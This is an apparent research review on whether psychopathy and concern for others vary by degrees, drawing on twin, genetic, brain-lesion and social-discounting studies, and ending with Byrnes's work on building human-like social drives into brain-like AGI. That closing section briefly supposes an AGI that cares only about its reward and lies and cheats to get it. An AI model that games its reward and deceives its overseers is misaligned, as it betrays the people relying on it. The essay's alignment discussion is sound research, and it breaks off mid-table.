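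An earlier study of the British twins divided the most callous tenth by anxiety and found no significant difference in heritability, which was 75 per cent for the less anxious children and 66 per cent for the more anxious. But the more anxious group had only 119 children, so the study could easily have missed a difference. In the newer analysis, the British parents' ratings of callousness were not very consistent from item to item, and measurement error counts as part of the environment that twins do not share. If parents rate anxious children less reliably, some of the increase may be error. If the newer finding is right, the mixture of causes changes gradually from child to child, and a single callousness score does not show this.

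### What DNA studies have found

Twin studies do not identify genes. Genome-wide association studies look for them by testing very many common DNA variants, one at a time, for a link with a trait. Viding, Price and colleagues (2013), in *Genetics of Callous-Unemotional Behavior in Children*, did this for callous-unemotional traits in 2,930 children from the British twin cohort, one from each pair. No variant reached the required level of significance. They also estimated the combined effect of all common variants by checking whether unrelated children with slightly more similar DNA were also more similar in callousness. The estimate was close to zero, although a twin analysis of the same measure in the same cohort found high heritability.

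One possible explanation is that the method adds up the separate effects of common variants, so it misses rare mutations and combinations of genes that matter only together. If these are what make callousness heritable, its causes are lumpier than a bell curve of scores would suggest. Twin studies may also overestimate heritability, or the sample may have been too small. By a standard approximation, the sampling error for 2,930 people is about 11 percentage points, so a true figure of 10 or 15 per cent could easily have come out near zero.

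A much larger study, *The Genetic Architecture of Self-Reported Psychopathy in Adults* (Tubbs, Mallard and colleagues, 2026), has now found a figure in that range. It was the first large genome-wide study of psychopathy itself, and analysed questionnaire scores from up to 10,558 adults. Common variants accounted for 12 to 14 per cent of the variation, and again no single variant was significant. The genetic correlation with antisocial behaviour was only 0.54, so callousness and antisocial conduct seem to differ in their genes as well as in their taxometric results. The sample included unusually many people with mood disorders and the scores were self-reported, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone.

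The study found no significant variant, although a sample of this size would almost certainly have detected a common variant that accounted for 1 per cent of the variation. The large cause in the earlier example, with an effect of 1 standard deviation in 2 per cent of people, accounts for nearly 2 per cent. It would not be visible in the curve of scores, but a genome-wide study should find it if it were a single variant that the DNA data captured. A hidden discrete cause of that kind is therefore unlikely. The study does not rule out different rare mutations, each confined to a few families, or non-genetic causes such as brain damage.

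### When part of the brain is lost

Brain damage is also the closest human evidence we have to a copy with a part missing, since it removes one component and leaves most others in place. Researchers have studied two regions most. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, helps people weigh rewards against drawbacks. The amygdala, a small structure deep in each temporal lobe, is important for fear.

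The best-known case of frontal damage in an adult is Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman whose skull was pierced by an iron bar in 1848. *Understanding Emotions* describes the case as unequivocal evidence that such damage affects personality, behaviour and emotional experience. But it is poor evidence about any one component, because the bar did most harm to the left ventromedial prefrontal cortex but also injured the frontal lobes on both sides. Later reconstructions suggest that it damaged connections in the temporal lobes too.

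*Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* reports an experiment with 25 patients whose brain damage was confined to this region, 15 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 40 healthy people. Participants chose between resting and squeezing for a reward, which went either to themselves or to another person. When the reward was for another person, the patients with ventromedial damage were less willing to work, exerted less force and earned less than either other group.

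The patients did less for others but did not stop altogether. Damage towards the middle of the region made people less prosocial, but damage towards the side made them more prosocial than patients with injuries elsewhere in the brain. These opposite effects from neighbouring injuries do not easily fit a simple idea of failing by degrees. Unwillingness to make an effort for others is also only one feature of callousness, and psychopathy involves much more.

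Damage present from birth may have wider effects. Clinicians described a 14-year-old boy, B.W., who was born with a malformation of the left ventromedial prefrontal cortex. He was aggressive, manipulative and callous, lacked empathy and had no respect for authority, which the clinicians considered consistent with psychopathy. He was also impulsive and hyperactive. The abnormality affected much of his social behaviour, which resembled psychopathy far more closely than the adult patients' reduced effort did.

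One explanation is that an adult has spent decades learning to care about other people and keeps much of what they learned, whereas a child with the malformation may never learn to care. But a single case cannot establish this. A malformed brain may have other abnormalities that a scan does not show, and clinicians would be less likely to notice a boy with the same malformation and an ordinary character.

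*What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* reports that people with amygdala damage show many of the laboratory deficits already mentioned, such as a weaker startle response and trouble recognising fear. This makes the amygdala a plausible cause of psychopathy. If a faulty amygdala were enough to make someone a psychopath, a person with no working amygdala should clearly be one.

S.M. is a woman who lost both amygdalae early in life to a rare illness, Urbach–Wiethe disease. In *Potential effects of severe bilateral amygdala damage on psychopathic personality features*, Lilienfeld, Sauvigné and colleagues (2018) gave her questionnaires on fear, heroism and the main components of psychopathy. Compared with the general population, she reported very little fear, poor self-control and more heroic behaviour. Her scores for coldheartedness and meanness were not elevated.

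Other reports of S.M.'s life agree. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) report in *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* that she gave her only winter coat to a freezing stranger while poor herself, and walked several miles through a severe thunderstorm to comfort a friend. These acts may partly reflect the absence of fear, since a storm deters most people. Similarly, psychologists found S.M. resilient and even "heroic", but Tranel notes in *Altered experience of emotion following bilateral amygdala damage* that she lacks some of the deepest negative emotions. But fearlessness does not explain why she wanted to comfort her friend. Losing her amygdala almost abolished her fear but apparently left her concern for others intact, and her condition resembles psychopathy only in its fearlessness and poor self-control.

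S.M. is one person, so Scheffer and colleagues tested a group. They asked 21 patients with damage to one amygdala, 22 with damage elsewhere and 24 healthy people to choose repeatedly between two decks of cards. Choosing one deck meant sharing the feelings of a child in a photograph, and choosing the other meant only describing the child's appearance. The amygdala patients chose to share feelings on 43 per cent of trials, the other patients on 39 per cent and the healthy participants on 52 per cent. The differences were not statistically significant, and a second task, on imagining another person's reactions, gave a similar result.

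Scheffer and colleagues had predicted that the amygdala patients would choose empathy more often than the others. The finding supported neither that prediction nor the idea that such damage makes people callous. It is only partly reassuring, because each patient still had one healthy amygdala, the study could detect only fairly large differences with groups of this size, and choosing to think about a child's feelings is easier than giving away a coat.

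Damage to part of the amygdala may have a different effect from damage to all of it. *The Amygdala and Politics*, a review, describes patients with Urbach–Wiethe disease who had damage only to the basolateral part of the amygdala. They were less generous than healthy people, and their generosity fell more steeply as social distance from the recipient increased. Scheffer and colleagues cite a seemingly opposite finding, that patients with basolateral damage are less discerning about whom they help. Either result would be a partial change in how people treat others, and neither amounts to psychopathy.

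Of these people, only B.W. became a psychopath in the full sense. The others did not simply move partway along the ordinary continuum either. S.M. has almost no fear, poor self-control and unusual kindness, a combination that few people with intact brains would have.

### Differences between people and changes within one

Taxometric studies compare different people, and the pattern of differences between them doesn't necessarily predict how one person would change after losing part of the brain. In 2003, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden distinguished differences between people from changes within one person for latent variables in general.

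Stopping distances, for example, vary continuously from car to car because tyres, brake pads and loads vary a little. It does not follow that cutting a car's brake line would lengthen its stopping distance only a little. We could learn little about that from a survey of stopping distances, because nearly all the cars in it would have working brake lines.

Heritability has the same limitation. A figure of 67 per cent for callousness means that genetic differences account for about two thirds of the variation among children, not that genes supplied two thirds of any one child's callousness. The causes of children's initial levels may also differ from the causes of their later development. Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, followed 8,958 British twin pairs from age 7 to 16. The initial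 level of callous-unemotional traits was 76.5 per cent heritable, but the change over the following years was only 43.6 per cent heritable. Both figures still describe differences between people, though the second concerns change.

A small piece of arithmetic shows why the distinction matters for a damaged or incomplete mind. Suppose that a person's concern for others depends on two components, A and B, such as noticing distress and being moved by it. Both equal 1 in a typical person and range from about 0.8 to 1.2 in the population. There are two ways they might combine:

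- averaging: concern = (A + B) / 2
- multiplying: concern = √(A × B)

For someone with A = 0.9 and B = 0.8, the first rule gives 0.850 and the second 0.849. Across the whole population, the two rules produce almost identical continuous scores, and no taxometric study could distinguish them. But if a typical person lost A completely, concern would fall by half under the first rule and to zero under the second.

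S.M.'s case can't clearly test either rule, because nobody knows whether the amygdala supplies a component of concern. Her case does suggest that people can lose much of their emotional capacity and still care about others. B.W.'s case suggests that some losses, if they come early enough, may take away most of that concern. A researcher who had only the scores of people with both components intact could not have predicted which loss would leave people still caring about others and which would remove most of their concern.

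## Concern for others measured from extreme altruists to people high in psychopathy

Psychologists can measure concern for others more directly than psychopathy scores do. They let people choose between benefiting themselves and benefiting someone else, and record how much they give up. If this concern varies by degrees, those amounts should decline gradually from the most generous people to the most callous.

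### The caring continuum and the kidney donors

Abigail Marsh, a psychologist at Georgetown University, studies both ends of this range. In her review *The Caring Continuum*, Marsh (2019) argues that people differ inherently in how much they care about others. In her account, the brain and hormone systems responsible first evolved to make parents look after their young, and humans now also use them to care for other people. Variation in these systems would help explain both extraordinary altruism and extreme aggression.

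Marsh studied the altruistic end by recruiting people who had given a kidney to a stranger. The usual explanations of helping do not account well for these donors. Kalenscher (2017), in the commentary *Love thy stranger as thyself*, points out that the recipient is not a relative and will not return the favour, and that other people sometimes frown on the donation.

In 2014 Marsh and colleagues published brain scans of 19 such donors and 20 people who had never donated an organ. The participants looked at fearful, angry and neutral faces in the scanner. According to Georgetown University Medical Center's *Brain Structure of Kidney Donors May Make Them More Altruistic*, the donors' right amygdala responded more strongly to the fearful faces, and they were relatively better at recognising fear. Their right amygdala was also 8 per cent larger, as Engelking reports in *Seat of Selflessness Found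 in Brains of Extreme Altruists*. A year earlier, the same team had shown pictures of painful injuries to 14 teenagers with psychopathic traits and found that their right amygdala was smaller and less active than other teenagers'.

The order of the donors, typical people and callous teenagers is consistent with a single scale of caring, but also with psychopaths being a separate class at the bottom. Averages for selected groups can't show how people are distributed between those groups.

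The brain findings are also less certain than the contrast suggests. Comparing 19 people with 20 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.9 standard deviations or more, and studies this small tend to overestimate the differences they do find. HPPR's *The Biology of Altruism* (2014), a public radio report, says that most of the tests found no difference between donors and controls. Running more tests makes it more likely that at least one will show a difference by chance.

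Later scans of donors found related differences, though not always in the same place. In *Amygdala-midbrain connectivity indicates a role for the mammalian parental care system*, donors read about people in need while also receiving subliminal signs of distress. Activity in their left amygdala and a midbrain region involved in parental care rose with the sympathy they felt. The British Psychological Society describes a study of 25 donors and 27 controls, which compared people's brain activity while they watched a stranger in pain with their activity while they were in pain themselves. The two overlapped more in donors than in controls. Both results support the idea that donors respond unusually strongly to distress, but neither exactly replicates the 2014 findings. The amygdala can't be the whole explanation, since S.M. lost hers and still cares about other people.

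### How much people give up as social distance grows

Social discounting tasks measure concern for others without a brain scanner. Participants imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, from their closest friend or relative at number 1 to someone they barely know at number 100. For several people on the list, they choose repeatedly between keeping an amount from $75 to $155 for themselves and splitting $150 equally with that person. Someone who switches from keeping to sharing at $115 is willing to give up $40, the difference between $115 and their $75 share.

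People generally give up less for those further down the list, and the decline follows the curve

v = V / (1 + kN),

where v is the amount given up for person number N, V is the amount before any discount for distance, and k is the rate of discounting. A higher k means that generosity falls off faster.

If V = $80 and N = 50, the amount is 80 / (1 + 0.06 × 50) = $20 when k = 0.06, and 80 / (1 + 0.015 × 50) ≈ $46 when k = 0.015. The table adds other distances and a third value of k. The middle value of k is close to the average for ordinary participants. The lowest and highest values differ from it by about as much as kidney donors and people very high in psychopathy, respectively, differ from that average in the studies below.

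| Person's place on the list | k = 0.015 | k = 0.06 | k = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $79 | $75 | $62 |
| 10 | $70 | $50 | $20 |
| 50 | $46 | $20 | $5 |
| 100 | $32 | $11 | $3 |

Because k and N appear only as a product, multiplying k by five has the same effect as making everyone five times as distant. A person with k = 0.30 gives up as much for the tenth person on the list as a person with k = 0.06 does for the fiftieth.

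Vekaria, Marsh and colleagues gave this task to kidney donors in 2017. The amounts donors would give up fell only slightly with social distance. According to Kalenscher, donors valued a complete stranger's welfare as much as controls valued that of a good acquaintance. To test whether donors simply felt close to everybody, the researchers also asked participants to place figures representing themselves and other people on a screen. Donors placed strangers as far from themselves as controls did, so they apparently cared about strangers without feeling unusually close to them.

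Kalenscher's main reservation is that the money was hypothetical and the donors presumably knew why the researchers had chosen them, so they might have answered as they thought an altruist should. But their donations were real, so this effect seems unlikely to explain all of their generosity in the task.

Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns*, extended the work to six kinds of altruist. They gave the discounting task to 217 altruists and 58 controls, and analysed the logarithm of k. For people who had donated a kidney to a stranger, this was 1.33 lower than for controls, so their k was about 0.26 times as high (e^(−1.33)). The table gives the other results, converted in the same way.

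| Group | k as a multiple of the controls' k | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Liver donors | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.68 |
| Kidney donors (to a stranger) | 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.65 |
| Humanitarian aid workers | 0.31 | 0.12 to 0.80 |
| Kidney donors (to a specified person) | 0.38 | 0.16 to 0.90 |
| People honoured for heroic rescues | 0.49 | 0.11 to 2.09 |
| Bone marrow donors | 0.53 | 0.20 to 1.41 |

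The estimates are spread between one-seventh and one-half of the controls' rate, which is consistent with a continuum, but the intervals are too wide to rank the groups. The intervals for the rescuers and the marrow donors also include no difference from the controls.

The altruists did not describe themselves as unusually empathetic. *Is costly punishment altruistic* likewise found no difference in self-reported empathy between kidney donors and controls. Rhoads and colleagues note that altruists tend to say in interviews that anyone would have done the same, and that they score high on a trait that combines honesty with humility. People who care a lot may underrate how much they care. Questionnaires about callousness also depend on people comparing themselves accurately with others, so they call for caution too.

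### Discounting by people very high in psychopathy

Studies of altruists cover only half of the proposed continuum. Nero, Dressel and colleagues (2025) studied much of the other half in *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting*. They recruited most of their high-psychopathy group through a charity's website, where visitors can take the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure, a questionnaire on boldness, meanness and disinhibition. The final group was 288 adults who scored above the 95th percentile for their gender, with an average above the 99th. Most of the 427 controls came from an online research panel.

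The high-psychopathy group discounted more steeply than the controls, by 0.91 standard deviations of log k. After adjustment for age, gender, income and intelligence, their k was about 4.8 times as high as the controls'. The controls' curve overlapped with that of the 26 controls in the 2017 donor study, so the donors and the high-psychopathy group were compared with roughly the same baseline.

The groups overlapped a good deal in how steeply they discounted. If log k is normally distributed, a difference of 0.91 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen member of the high-psychopathy group would discount more steeply than a randomly chosen control about 74 per cent of the time. In the other 26 per cent of pairs, the person with very high psychopathy would be more generous by this measure. On the psychopathy questionnaire, the groups were about 3.5 standard deviations apart and hardly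 overlapped.

When Nero and colleagues considered meanness, boldness and disinhibition together, meanness was the only part of psychopathy that predicted discounting. Discounting accounted for only about 4 per cent of the difference between the groups in antisocial behaviour.

Some of the high-psychopathy group may not have been psychopaths in the clinical sense. Nero and colleagues interviewed 44 of them with the screening version of Hare's checklist, and the average score was 14.3, below the usual clinical cutoff of 18. The group had also sought out information about psychopathy, which many callous people would never do. The money was again hypothetical.

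Earlier studies had found weaker relationships or none. Three gave undergraduates altered versions of the task. In two, students with more psychopathic traits were less generous, and the third found no relationship. Few students score very high on psychopathy, which makes any relationship harder to detect. Sharp (2011) found steeper discounting in boys with clinically serious behaviour problems, but such problems are not the same as callousness.

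Kuper-Smith, Voulgaris and colleagues (2024) used PCL-R ratings rather than questionnaire scores in *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners*. They asked 35 German prisoners to divide imaginary money with an anonymous person and to play several related games. Neither the total PCL-R score nor either factor predicted how generous the men were. However, a sample of 35 is likely to reveal a correlation only if it is about 0.45 or stronger, and only one of the men scored 30 or more. The study is weak evidence about psychopaths, and the best evidence for the callous end of the range still comes from one large study with self-selected participants.

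### Looking for a step at high scores

Concern for others might drop abruptly at some level of psychopathy (a step) or start to fall faster (a bend). Nero and colleagues analysed psychopathy both as two groups and as a continuous score. Comparing the two analyses gives a rough test for a step or bend, although they did not present it as a test.

Being in the high-psychopathy group correlated at about 0.41 with log k, which is another way of expressing the difference of 0.91 standard deviations. It correlated at about 0.87 with the psychopathy score. Suppose that discounting jumps at the cutoff and is unrelated to the score on either side. The correlation between score and log k should then be

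0.87 × 0.41 ≈ 0.36.

Suppose instead that log k rises in a straight line with the score, and that the cutoff has no special importance. Group membership is then just a cruder version of the score, and the correlation should be

0.41 / 0.87 ≈ 0.47.

The reported correlation was 0.43, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.36 to 0.48. This is closer to the value for a straight line, so a steady decline in concern fits better than a pure step at the cutoff. A decline that steepens somewhere between the two groups would also fit. A difference in recruitment would too, since visitors to a website about psychopathy and paid members of a research panel may differ in generosity for other reasons.

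The paper's discussion makes this less certain, because it gives the correlation as 0.35, which is what a step would produce. The regression results agree much better with 0.43, so the lower figure is probably an error. The data are public, and plotting log k against the score within each group would be a better test than this arithmetic.

Nero and colleagues report some nonlinear effects, but these concern antisocial behaviour. Steeper discounting was associated with more antisocial behaviour in the high-psychopathy group but not among controls. If low concern leads to harmful conduct only in people who are already high in psychopathy, behaviour could change abruptly even while concern declined smoothly. But this discounting effect disappeared when they treated psychopathy as a continuous score, so it is weak evidence of nonlinearity. They also found that antisocial behaviour decreased with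 age among controls and increased with age in the high-psychopathy group.

A taxometric analysis of this task alone could not settle the question either, because such analyses require a difference of at least 1.25 standard deviations between groups. The two groups here differed by only 0.91, even though they were extremely far apart in psychopathy. Researchers would need several measures of concern that each separate people better than discounting does.

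The task also can't distinguish people who are indifferent to others from people who would pay to see them worse off, which is where a difference in kind might appear. In the last choice for each person on the list, a participant can keep $75 or let both people have $75. Sharing costs the participant nothing, but someone who still refuses is scored as giving up zero, and the curve v = V / (1 + kN) never goes below zero.

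Some callous people may well have less than zero concern for others. Foulkes, McCrory and colleagues (2014), in *Inverted Social Reward*, asked 505 people what they enjoyed about dealing with others. Those with more psychopathic traits took more pleasure in treating people callously. Indifference to someone's suffering and enjoyment of it could be points on one scale that runs smoothly through zero, as temperature does in Celsius, even though they lead to very different behaviour and many people would call them different in kind. To test this, researchers would need a task in which participants can pay to reduce what someone else gets.

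### Working and learning for someone else

People can give up things other than money to help others. In *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity*, Contreras-Huerta, Lockwood and colleagues (2020) measured 325 online volunteers' effort and willingness to harm, and treated psychopathic traits as continuous throughout.

In the effort task, participants chose between resting for one credit and ticking boxes quickly for two to four credits. On half of the 48 trials the credits went to the participant, and on the other half to an unknown person. The researchers modelled the value of working as

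value = R − λE²,

where R is the reward, E is the effort and λ is how much effort puts the person off. Each participant has one λ for themselves and another for the other person. Suppose that the reward is 4 and the effort is 3, in arbitrary units. With λ = 0.1 the value of working is 3.1, well above the 1 credit for resting. With λ = 0.4 it is only 0.4, and the person would usually rest. People are generally less willing to work for a stranger's reward than for their own.

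In the harm task, participants imagined earning money by allowing electric shocks to themselves or to a stranger. A parameter κ, between 0 and 1, sets how much money a person requires for each extra shock. A person with κ = 0.2 accepts an extra shock for anything over a quarter of a unit of money, since 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, whereas a person with κ = 0.8 requires more than four units.

People who reacted more strongly to emotional events were more willing to work for a stranger and more reluctant to profit from the stranger's pain. Those with more of the emotional traits of psychopathy tended to do less for others. The pattern spanned measures of psychopathy, apathy, empathy and difficulty identifying one's own feelings. Low concern for others therefore seems to be part of a broader lack of emotional response, at least among ordinary volunteers. *Individual differences in empathy are associated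 with apathy-motivation* cites an earlier study with a similar result, in which people with more psychopathic traits showed a larger drop in willingness to make an effort when the reward went to someone else instead of themselves.

Concern for others also affects how quickly people learn to help. *Ageing is associated with disrupted reinforcement learning* reports an experiment in which 152 adults, aged either 18 to 36 or 60 to 80, learned which actions won rewards for themselves, for another person or for nobody. In models of this kind, each result changes the learner's expectation by

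change = α × (reward − expected reward),

where α is the learning rate. Someone who expects 0.5 and gets 1 will expect 0.65 next time if α is 0.3, but only 0.55 if α is 0.1. The younger adults learned faster for themselves than for another person. Across the sample, people with more of the affective and interpersonal traits of psychopathy learned less well on another person's behalf.

These are differences of degree, but few people in these samples are likely to have scored very high, so a straight line fitted to the data would show little sign of a sudden change among the highest scorers. The studies do show that ordinary people with somewhat more callous traits tend to do somewhat less for others in several quite different tasks. *A Behavioral Measure of Costly Helping* replicated a link between costly helping and callous-unemotional traits in male adolescents, a group in which severe cases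 are easier to find.

How much concern a task reveals also depends on what is at stake. In *Avoiding Pain to Others Motivates Effortful Prosocial Behavior*, people made as much physical effort to reduce a stranger's pain as to reduce their own. The same person might therefore look indifferent when a stranger stands to gain a little money but caring when the stranger is about to be hurt. *Social discounting of pain* fits a model with two separate quantities, the rate (k) at which concern falls with social distance and a general level of altruism independent of distance. Two people could then have the same k and still differ greatly in how much they care about others.

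### Whether the two ends are opposites

Even if each measure varies smoothly, altruists and psychopaths need not be at opposite ends of a single dimension. Rhoads and colleagues think they are, and describe altruism as roughly the willingness to let others exploit you. *What Is Prosocial Development* objects to treating prosocial and antisocial behaviour as two ends of one dimension, because a person can do neither, or both. A recluse may never harm or help anyone, and a gangster may be devoted to his family. This objection applies to behaviour more than to motivation, and a theory in which concern falls with social distance can explain the gangster, whose concern may just fall very steeply (a very high k).

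Heroism is a harder case because *Psychopathy and Pride*, like several earlier studies, found that people who reported more heroic acts also reported more antisocial ones. Fearlessness could explain both, since it makes it easier to run into a burning building or rob a shop. People usually deliberate for a long time before donating a kidney, so a donor may be afraid but go ahead because concern for the recipient outweighs the fear. In Rhoads and colleagues' study, heroic rescuers' discounting did not differ reliably from that of controls. This loosely fits the distinction, but even the full sample included only 27 rescuers.

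Donors' moral views are also only partly the opposite of a psychopath's. Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022), in *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, compared 61 donors with 58 controls. Donors cared more about avoiding harm and about helping people impartially, as one would expect of a psychopath's opposite. But they placed no more weight than controls on the other moral concerns, and contrary to the researchers' predictions, the two groups' basic values did not differ.

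Social discounting gives little information about the mechanism, because different causes could raise k by the same amount. For example, a person's k might be high because they don't notice what others need, or because they notice and don't care. Kalenscher notes that coldheartedness explained only a relatively small part of the variation in discounting in the 2017 donor study, so something else must contribute to k even at the generous end.

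Experiments that change people's concern for others would be more informative than comparisons between groups. Rhoads, O'Connell and colleagues (2023) attempted this in *Neural responses underlying extraordinary altruists' generosity for socially distant others*, using training in loving-kindness meditation, which aims to cultivate goodwill towards others. Activity in brain regions involved in social decisions tracked the value that the discounting model predicted people would place on others' welfare. The training made the choices feel harder but changed neither that activity nor how much people gave.

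## Copying human social drives and the ways a copy can be wrong

The programmers of a brain-like AGI could easily turn one of its social drives up or down and watch the effect, because they would have written the drives themselves. Nobody knows how to do this in a person. Byrnes, a physicist by training who now studies brain algorithms at the research organisation Astera, has spent years working on which drives programmers should give such an AGI.

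In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines a team that has built a brain-like AGI that cares only about its reward and lies and cheats to get it. The team knows this is a problem and asks what reward function to use instead. Byrnes starts from the human reward function because it sometimes produces people who are kind, helpful and honest. He argues that if people can bring about a good future, an AGI that resembles them closely enough presumably can too.

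He does not want an exact copy. Human drives also produce status-seeking and bloodlust, which would be dangerous in a powerful AI, and they have only operated in human bodies and cultures. An AGI's drives could therefore differ from human ones by design as well as by accident, and deliberate changes can also have unforeseen effects.

### From another person's pain to a motive to help

Social drives are hard to build because a brain has to learn nearly everything it knows about other people. Genes cannot specify which pattern of brain activity will represent a particular friend's disappointment, yet that pattern has to trigger an innate reaction. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem and proposes a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). He divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, mainly the cortex, and a part whose wiring is largely innate, the hypothalamus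 and brainstem, which issues the rewards.

Suppose that you see your friend Zoe fall and hurt her knee. In Byrnes's account, roughly the following happens in a moment.

1. Innate detectors for faces, voices and human movement respond to Zoe and switch on a signal that marks her as a person.
2. This signal briefly cuts off your attention to the state of your own body. Any feeling that your cortex represents at that moment is then part of your idea of Zoe.
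3. A predictor that has learned from your own past pains responds to that feeling and sends a signal of displeasure to the innate part of the brain. Because the person signal is on, the displeasure counts as Zoe's.
4. An innate setting marks Zoe as a friend or an enemy. A friend's displeasure is unpleasant for you, and an enemy's is pleasant.
5. Your physiological arousal, which jumps when an encounter seems important, makes the reaction stronger or weaker.

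In a much simplified form,

reward = c × s × a × f,

where f is the pleasure (positive) or displeasure (negative) that the other person seems to feel, and a is your arousal. The friend-or-enemy setting s runs from +1 for a close friend to −1 for a hated enemy, and c is 1 if your brain has registered a person and 0 if it has not.

When the other person is a friend, or someone you look up to, Byrnes calls the result Sympathy Reward. *Social drives 1* (2025) explains how it becomes a motive. Whatever a person was thinking of just before a reward arrived starts to seem good. If you help Zoe up and she looks relieved, your discomfort eases, and helping her begins to seem worth doing for its own sake. This learned desire lasts only while it keeps predicting reward, so you would soon unlearn it if helping people never made you feel better.

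It is unpleasant to believe that a friend is miserable, even if the friend is in another city. Byrnes explains this by comparing it to fear of a spider. Learned predictions can trigger the innate reaction, just as seeing the spider can, so it is unpleasant merely to believe that there is a spider behind you, even with your eyes closed.

Approval Reward comes from the same circuit when the other person is thinking about you. Byrnes explains in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* that it is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. If Zoe looks you in the eye or calls your name, she gets your attention while she is thinking about you. When she is pleased at such moments, it is often with you, so you learn to want her to like you. Byrnes traces helpfulness, pride and respect for social norms to this reward, along with vanity and lying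 to avoid blame. People can also get a little of it by imagining what someone they admire would think, which gives them some reason to follow norms even when alone.

The circuit has two more outputs, which apply to enemies. Schadenfreude Reward makes their suffering pleasant, and Provocation Reward makes it pleasant to pick fights with them. Byrnes thinks programmers can and should leave both out of an AGI.

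The same circuit can produce different personalities. Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but hardly at all to a voice across the room will get most of their social rewards while other people are thinking about them. In Byrnes's account, that person will grow up wanting admiration more than other people's happiness, even though the same neurons produce both desires.

Byrnes acknowledges that much of this is guesswork. He is sure that the brain has innate detectors for other people and that learning extends what they respond to. He is fairly confident that the brain momentarily simulates other people's feelings. His proposed circuit for turning those simulations into compassion or spite is more speculative, and he calls it "oversimplified at best". To his knowledge, nobody has yet found the neurons that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy.

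### Psychopathy as dials at unusual settings

Byrnes applied this way of thinking to psychopathy in a reply to an online essay about how to avoid building psychopathic AI. The essay attributed psychopathy to two deficits, and Byrnes objected to the word "deficit". If most people enjoy frightening films and one person doesn't, that person's brain isn't necessarily broken. There may be "an analog dial in everyone's brain", with that person's at an unusual setting.

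Byrnes suggested two such settings for psychopathy. In one, social experiences affect the person much less than usual. Guilt and shame, which other people find impossible to ignore, are faint, and caring for someone brings little pleasure. This would account for most of what Factor 1 of the PCL-R describes, including the lack of remorse and empathy. In the other, life in general is under-stimulating, so the person does unusual things to relieve boredom. This fits the impulsive, thrill-seeking side of Factor 2, and Byrnes thinks it may also explain some cruelty. The two settings are related, which would help explain why the two factors correlate.

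Byrnes has since offered a simpler version in which both come from low physiological arousal. In this version, arousal multiplies the social rewards but not most other innate rewards, such as those for food, so a person with low arousal would have weak social drives and a normal appetite. In a comment on *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he agreed that sociopaths, his word for such people, basically have weak Approval Reward and weak Sympathy Reward. He attributed the desire to dominate others to a separate drive, which may be strong in some of them.

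The evidence he cites for low arousal is suggestive at best. The psychologist Adrian Raine has said that a low resting heart rate is the best physiological indicator of which young people will become violent criminals. Daniel Waschbusch, also a psychologist, found that severely callous children behaved better on stimulant medication. But violent crime is a poor measure of callousness, and stimulants also reduce impulsivity, so the children may have behaved better without becoming less callous.

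If Byrnes is right, psychopathy offers some support for the idea that a flawed copy would fail by degrees. A copy with slightly weak social drives would be like a person with slightly weak social drives, and the studies of callousness and giving suggest that such people are common and only somewhat less concerned about others. Byrnes also hopes to explain human personality by innate drives that differ in strength from person to person. But that is still a research plan, and the human evidence for it would cover only the strengths that people actually have.

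### Psychopathy as missing abilities

The essay Byrnes was answering attributed the callous side of psychopathy to a lack of automatic theory of mind. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people think and feel, and most people use it without trying. In 2018, Drayton and colleagues tested this in 106 men in a high-security prison. Each man looked at pictures of a human figure and some dots, and judged sometimes whether he could see a given number of dots, and sometimes whether the figure could. People usually answer questions about their own view more slowly when the figure sees a different number of dots. The higher a man's PCL-R score, the less this slowed him down. But when the question was about the figure's view, men with high scores had as much interference from their own view as the other men did.

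Psychopaths can therefore take another person's perspective but seem to do so less automatically. According to the essay, this suggests that they can choose whether to consider how their actions affect others, whereas most people have no choice. Having that choice would make it much easier to exploit someone.

The essay traces the antisocial side of psychopathy to poor learning from punishment. In a 2004 experiment by Blair and colleagues, eight numbers appeared on a screen ten times each, and participants decided each time whether to press a key. Pressing won between 1 and 2,000 points for four of the numbers and lost the same amounts for the other four. Psychopaths learned to press for the winning numbers as well as other people did, but they pressed more often for the losing ones. Larger losses reduced these mistakes in the other participants but not in the psychopaths. The essay compares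 psychopaths to toddlers who never learn from their playmates' reactions that hitting is a bad way to make friends.

Byrnes thought that the same results could come from unusually strong or weak drives. Perhaps the psychopaths learned normally but did not much mind losing points, or found it fun to press the key and see what happened. Most people may practise perspective taking all their lives because it feels good, while people who get little reward from it may fall out of the habit. The accounts overlap more than they seem to, since the essay also says that psychopaths may feel punishment less strongly.

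Radecki and colleagues gave questionnaires to prisoners, and the results fit Byrnes's account slightly better, because low perspective taking was associated with Factor 2 and not with the callous traits of Factor 1. The results aren't conclusive, though, because a questionnaire can't measure an effect as fast as the one in the dots experiment.

A copy would fail differently under the two accounts. According to the essay, programmers should build models that predict how each possible action would affect other people, and make the AI consult them before every action. A copy would go wrong if the programmers left this step out or let the AI skip it. In software, that is a yes-or-no matter, even though the prisoners in the dots experiment varied by degrees. Byrnes's account suggests that an AI could make these predictions before every action and still not care about the people affected. Somebody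 has to decide how much weight to give other people's feelings against the AI's other goals, and that weight can vary by degrees.

An AI needs both the ability to recognise what others feel and a reason to act on it, and it could fail at either. We can learn little about a machine that entirely lacks one of these from a person who has the other at a normal level.

### Drives that are too weak, missing or unbalanced

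The formula above helps sort the possible errors. The table applies it to Zoe's fall, with invented numbers. A negative reward is the healthy response here because it is the discomfort that motivates someone to help.

| Error in the copy | c | s | a | f | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | +1 | 1 | −4 | −4 |
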